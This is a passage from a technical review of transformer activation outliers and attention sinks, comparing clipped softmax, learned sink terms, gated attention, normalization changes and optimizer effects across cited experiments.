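Every token can attend to this extra entry, so it can serve as a sink. The paper compares a small GPT-2 trained with this change on about two billion tokens with an ordinary GPT-2 and one whose texts all began with a learned sink token. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this figure a perplexity, but it is more likely a loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21.

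The ordinary model and the one with the sink token developed massive activations. The model with the added keys and values did not, and its heads gave most of their attention to the added keys, even in layer 1. The sink token may not have prevented massive activations because its key is still computed from a normalized hidden state, while the added key *k′* is a free parameter.

Three simpler changes did not eliminate the massive activations. The first fixed *k′* and *v′* at zero, which lets a head scale its output down but adds no constant. The second added a learned value directly to the output, which supplies the constant without the scaling. The third appended one learned number to each query and key. Training a model with a learned *k′* and with *v′* fixed at zero would show whether the network needs the constant or only a sink score that depends on the query.

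### Attention that can output nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced outliers to heads that leave a token's hidden state unchanged. In two late layers of BERT-base, over 97% of the outliers they counted were on separators, periods and commas, the tokens that such heads attend to. A softmax weight can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. LayerNorm limits the input to attention, so the MLP before it has to write ever larger values. To break this chain, they stretched the softmax and cut off the ends:

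$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

A negative γ makes small weights exactly zero, and a ζ above one makes large weights exactly one. The BERT-base model had 109 million parameters and was trained on sequences of up to 128 tokens.

| γ | ζ | Weights that change to 0 or 1 | Largest value | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
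| 0 | 1.03 | above 97.1% | 741 | 4.49 | 1,469 |
| −0.003 | 1 | below 0.3% | 688 | 4.46 | 636 |
| −0.03 | 1 | below 2.9% | 20 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

Only the last setting, with γ = −0.03, removes the large outliers, and it also slightly improves perplexity. The outliers probably disappear because a head can now output nothing without needing an attention sink. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each one a weight of 0.78%. Setting γ to −0.03 reduces all these weights to zero, while −0.003 leaves them positive.

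The same arithmetic suggests that clipped softmax has a problem in decoders, where the tenth token can attend to only ten tokens. Uniform attention gives each 10%, well above the cut-off. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that the original clipped softmax does not work for decoders but a modified version does.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a simpler change, adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, which is the same as giving each head an extra key and value of zero. In a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, this lowered the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without affecting training or performance. The outlier dimensions remained, as the massive activations did in Sun and colleagues' version, so giving heads a way to stay idle did not remove the large values in these decoders. With this change,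 a head's output can still only approach zero, which may leave some of the pressure that Bondarenko and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned version of the extra term. With a learned number *b* for each head, the attention weights are

$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no attention sinks on real tokens in GPT-OSS, but measurements of its massive activations conflict. If the large peak that Chen and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b is a massive activation in the usual sense, GPT-OSS resembles the GPT-2 variant with a zero key and value, because its learned sink also has no value vector to supply a constant. None of these measurements comes from a controlled comparison, because OpenAI has not released a matching model without the learned sinks.

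### Gated attention

A gate lets a head lower its output directly. If *Y* is the output of attention and *X* the normalized hidden state, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where σ returns numbers between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a gate of this kind for BERT and other small models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested many variants in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the largest value in each layer's hidden state, averaged over layers.

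| Gate | Largest value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per coordinate of each head | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row can never close more than halfway. It leaves the sink and the large values almost unchanged, so the ability to shut off a head's output seems to make them unnecessary. This gate still gives nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, so the improvement does not come only from removing outliers. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to the nonlinear step that a gate inserts between the value and output matrices. Extra parameters do not explain the improvement, since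 using the same 201 million for more query heads gave a perplexity of 5.953.

They also write that gating the values does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their table it falls from 46.7% to 29.7%. The result still shows that a fairly strong sink can exist with much smaller activations.

The gate also lowered perplexity in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion training tokens. In a 48-layer version trained with a very high learning rate, it lowered perplexity from 9.195 to 7.325. The released model Qwen3-Next also has a gate in its attention, which may explain why it has no massive activations.

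### Separating spikes from sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether massive activations, which they call spikes, and attention sinks can exist without each other. They trained LLaMA-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function based on tanh(α*x*) that acts on each coordinate separately.

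| Change | Largest value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, but input normalization only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate per head, computed from the hidden state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate per head, the same for every input | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
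| Training loss only from position 1,024 on | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only from position 2,048 on | 7,193 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 291 | 4.1% | 11.3 |

The three changes to normalization shrink the spikes but leave the sinks. An RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can write to one coordinate, so a sudden jump to 2,500 is impossible unless the gains are very large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write that such changes can eliminate massive activations. However, the values of 520 and 153 may still count as massive under the 2024 definition, which starts at a magnitude of 100, so "shrink" is more accurate than "eliminate" for those two models.

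Training only on late positions reduces the share of heads with a sink to 13% but increases the largest value tenfold. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The spikes may grow for a different reason. Training doesn't score predictions at the first 1,023 positions, so large values there can't increase the loss at those positions.

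Two of the changes that reduce sinks, very short heads and training from position 2,048, also raise perplexity. Short heads have less capacity for everything else, so their higher perplexity does not measure the effect of losing the sinks alone.

They also suggest that the share of heads with a sink reflects how well training has gone, but their own results are mixed. Doubling the training data raised the share to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5. Keeping the learning rate high to the end also raised the share, to 56.8%, but with a worse perplexity of 10.7.

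### The cost of removing outliers without a substitute

Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that removing outliers without replacing their rescaling effect harms training. But in their clipping runs that did not fail, the loss rose by at most 0.006. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could not have detected increases this small, because they report perplexity to one decimal place, and at a perplexity of around 10, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.01 in the loss. The two papers therefore don't conflict on this point.

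They do conflict over DynamicTanh. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained these models, each with two billion parameters, on 120 billion tokens:

| Normalization | Gate on attention | Gate after normalization | Largest value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | no | no | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| RMSNorm | yes | no | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| RMSNorm | yes | yes | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh | no | no | 73 | 2.216 |
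| DynamicTanh | yes | no | 32 | 2.041 |
| DynamicTanh | yes | yes | 53 | 1.969 |

Without gates, DynamicTanh raises the loss by 0.252 over the ordinary model's. The paper's figure of 0.259 is the difference from the model with gated attention. With both gates, the loss is only 0.005 above the ordinary model's. The rescaling hypothesis predicts this recovery, because the gates can do the rescaling that DynamicTanh cannot.

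Part of the 0.252 increase in loss may also come from the ungated DynamicTanh model's low learning rate. The paper gives no result for the ordinary model at that rate, but in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model, dividing the learning rate by four raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, which is an increase in loss of about 0.16. The gated DynamicTanh models used a learning rate four times as high as the ungated one, so faster training could also explain part of their recovery.

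Changing the MLP gives cleaner evidence. In the ordinary model, replacing SiLU with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, lowered the largest value from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011 at the same learning rate. With gated attention, the sigmoid version reached a loss of 1.955, slightly better than the SiLU version's 1.957.

Scaling each dimension by its own learned factor before normalization moved outliers into parameters. In the model with gated attention, this lowered the largest value in the residual stream from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. The normalization still received large values, but the factors now produced many of them.

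Models without softmax attention fit this explanation less easily. A model with linear attention had a largest value of 510 and reached a loss of 1.933, which was a lower loss than that of any model above. Softmax and its sinks are therefore not essential for a low loss. But this form of linear attention has its own gates, which may also have substituted for the sinks.

In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters and gated attention, adding the gate after normalization raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. More than a third of the gain came from one mathematics test. After compression to 4 bits, the average was 50.9 without this gate and 53.4 with it.

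### What the optimizer explains

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, so it does not treat any coordinate differently. Because of this difference, Elhage and colleagues, in Anthropic's 2023 study, suspected that Adam aligns large values with coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus then compared the two optimizers using excess kurtosis, which measures how extreme a few values are compared with the rest and is zero for a normal distribution. *S2D* (2026) summarizes this evidence and reports that excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam and stays much lower with SGD.

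Kaul and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-2. Ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. But the SGD model had the highest perplexity, so it may have lacked outliers partly because it learned less. They then designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling. Together with the changed softmax, it lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, and they reported no loss of performance.

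*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also contrasts Adam, which scales each weight separately, with optimizers such as Shampoo, which scale whole matrices of gradients. According to *S2D*'s summary of that work, making Adam's learning rates less adaptive reduces outliers. *S2D* concludes that the outliers' extreme sizes result mainly from optimization and that the model does not need them.

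The kurtosis results do not support that conclusion, because kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates. If one direction dominates a hidden state with 768 dimensions, the kurtosis is close to 768 when that direction is a coordinate axis and about 3 when it is a random direction. The dominant component is equally large in both cases, as in the earlier example of rotating the residual stream. OrthoAdam could therefore have spread a dominant direction over many coordinates without removing it. To test this, one could measure how much of each hidden state lies along its strongest direction, then remove that direction and see whether the model still works.

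### The argument for "artifact"

The argument that outliers are artifacts of training has three premises:

1. Developers can train a model that has no outliers.
2. That model performs as well as a comparable model with outliers.
3. Nothing else in the new model does the work that the outliers did.

If all three are true, the task requires neither the outliers nor the function they serve. The first two alone support only the weaker conclusion that the task does not require the outliers themselves.

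There is good evidence that developers can avoid massive activations and strong sinks in models ranging from a small GPT-2 to a 15-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Dimensions that are large on most tokens are harder to remove, as the residual sink in Qwen3-Next shows. *μnit Scaling* (2025), which presents a method for training with 8-bit numbers, reports that its models with 1 to 13 billion parameters lack the outliers that standard models have in their block inputs, but it does not identify the cause.

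There is also good evidence that models trained without outliers perform as well as ordinary ones, to within about 1% in perplexity. Most of this evidence comes from single training runs, and the seven-billion-parameter models were trained on only 100 billion tokens. The gated models were trained for longer and usually did better than the ordinary ones, but gates also improve models in ways besides removing outliers.

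The third premise has the least support. Learned keys and values, learned factors before normalization, and gates all give the model another way to do what the outliers did. The extra RMSNorm provides no obvious substitute for massive activations, but the sinks remain, and so does whatever function they serve. This experiment therefore shows that sinks don't require massive activations of the usual size, but not that a model can do without sinks or gates. For residual sinks, the closest test of the premise is the run with gated attention that cut off all values above 10. Loss rose by only 0.003, although other coordinates below the limit could have taken over the rescaling.

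Results from gates that don't depend on the input are evidence against the third premise for attention sinks. Such a gate can weaken a head for every token but can't switch it off for only some tokens. With these gates, the first token still received 36.4% of attention in Qiu, Wang and colleagues' model, and 41.3% of heads had a sink in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model. The sinks largely disappeared only when the gate depended on the hidden state, which suggests that this kind of gate does what the sinks had done.
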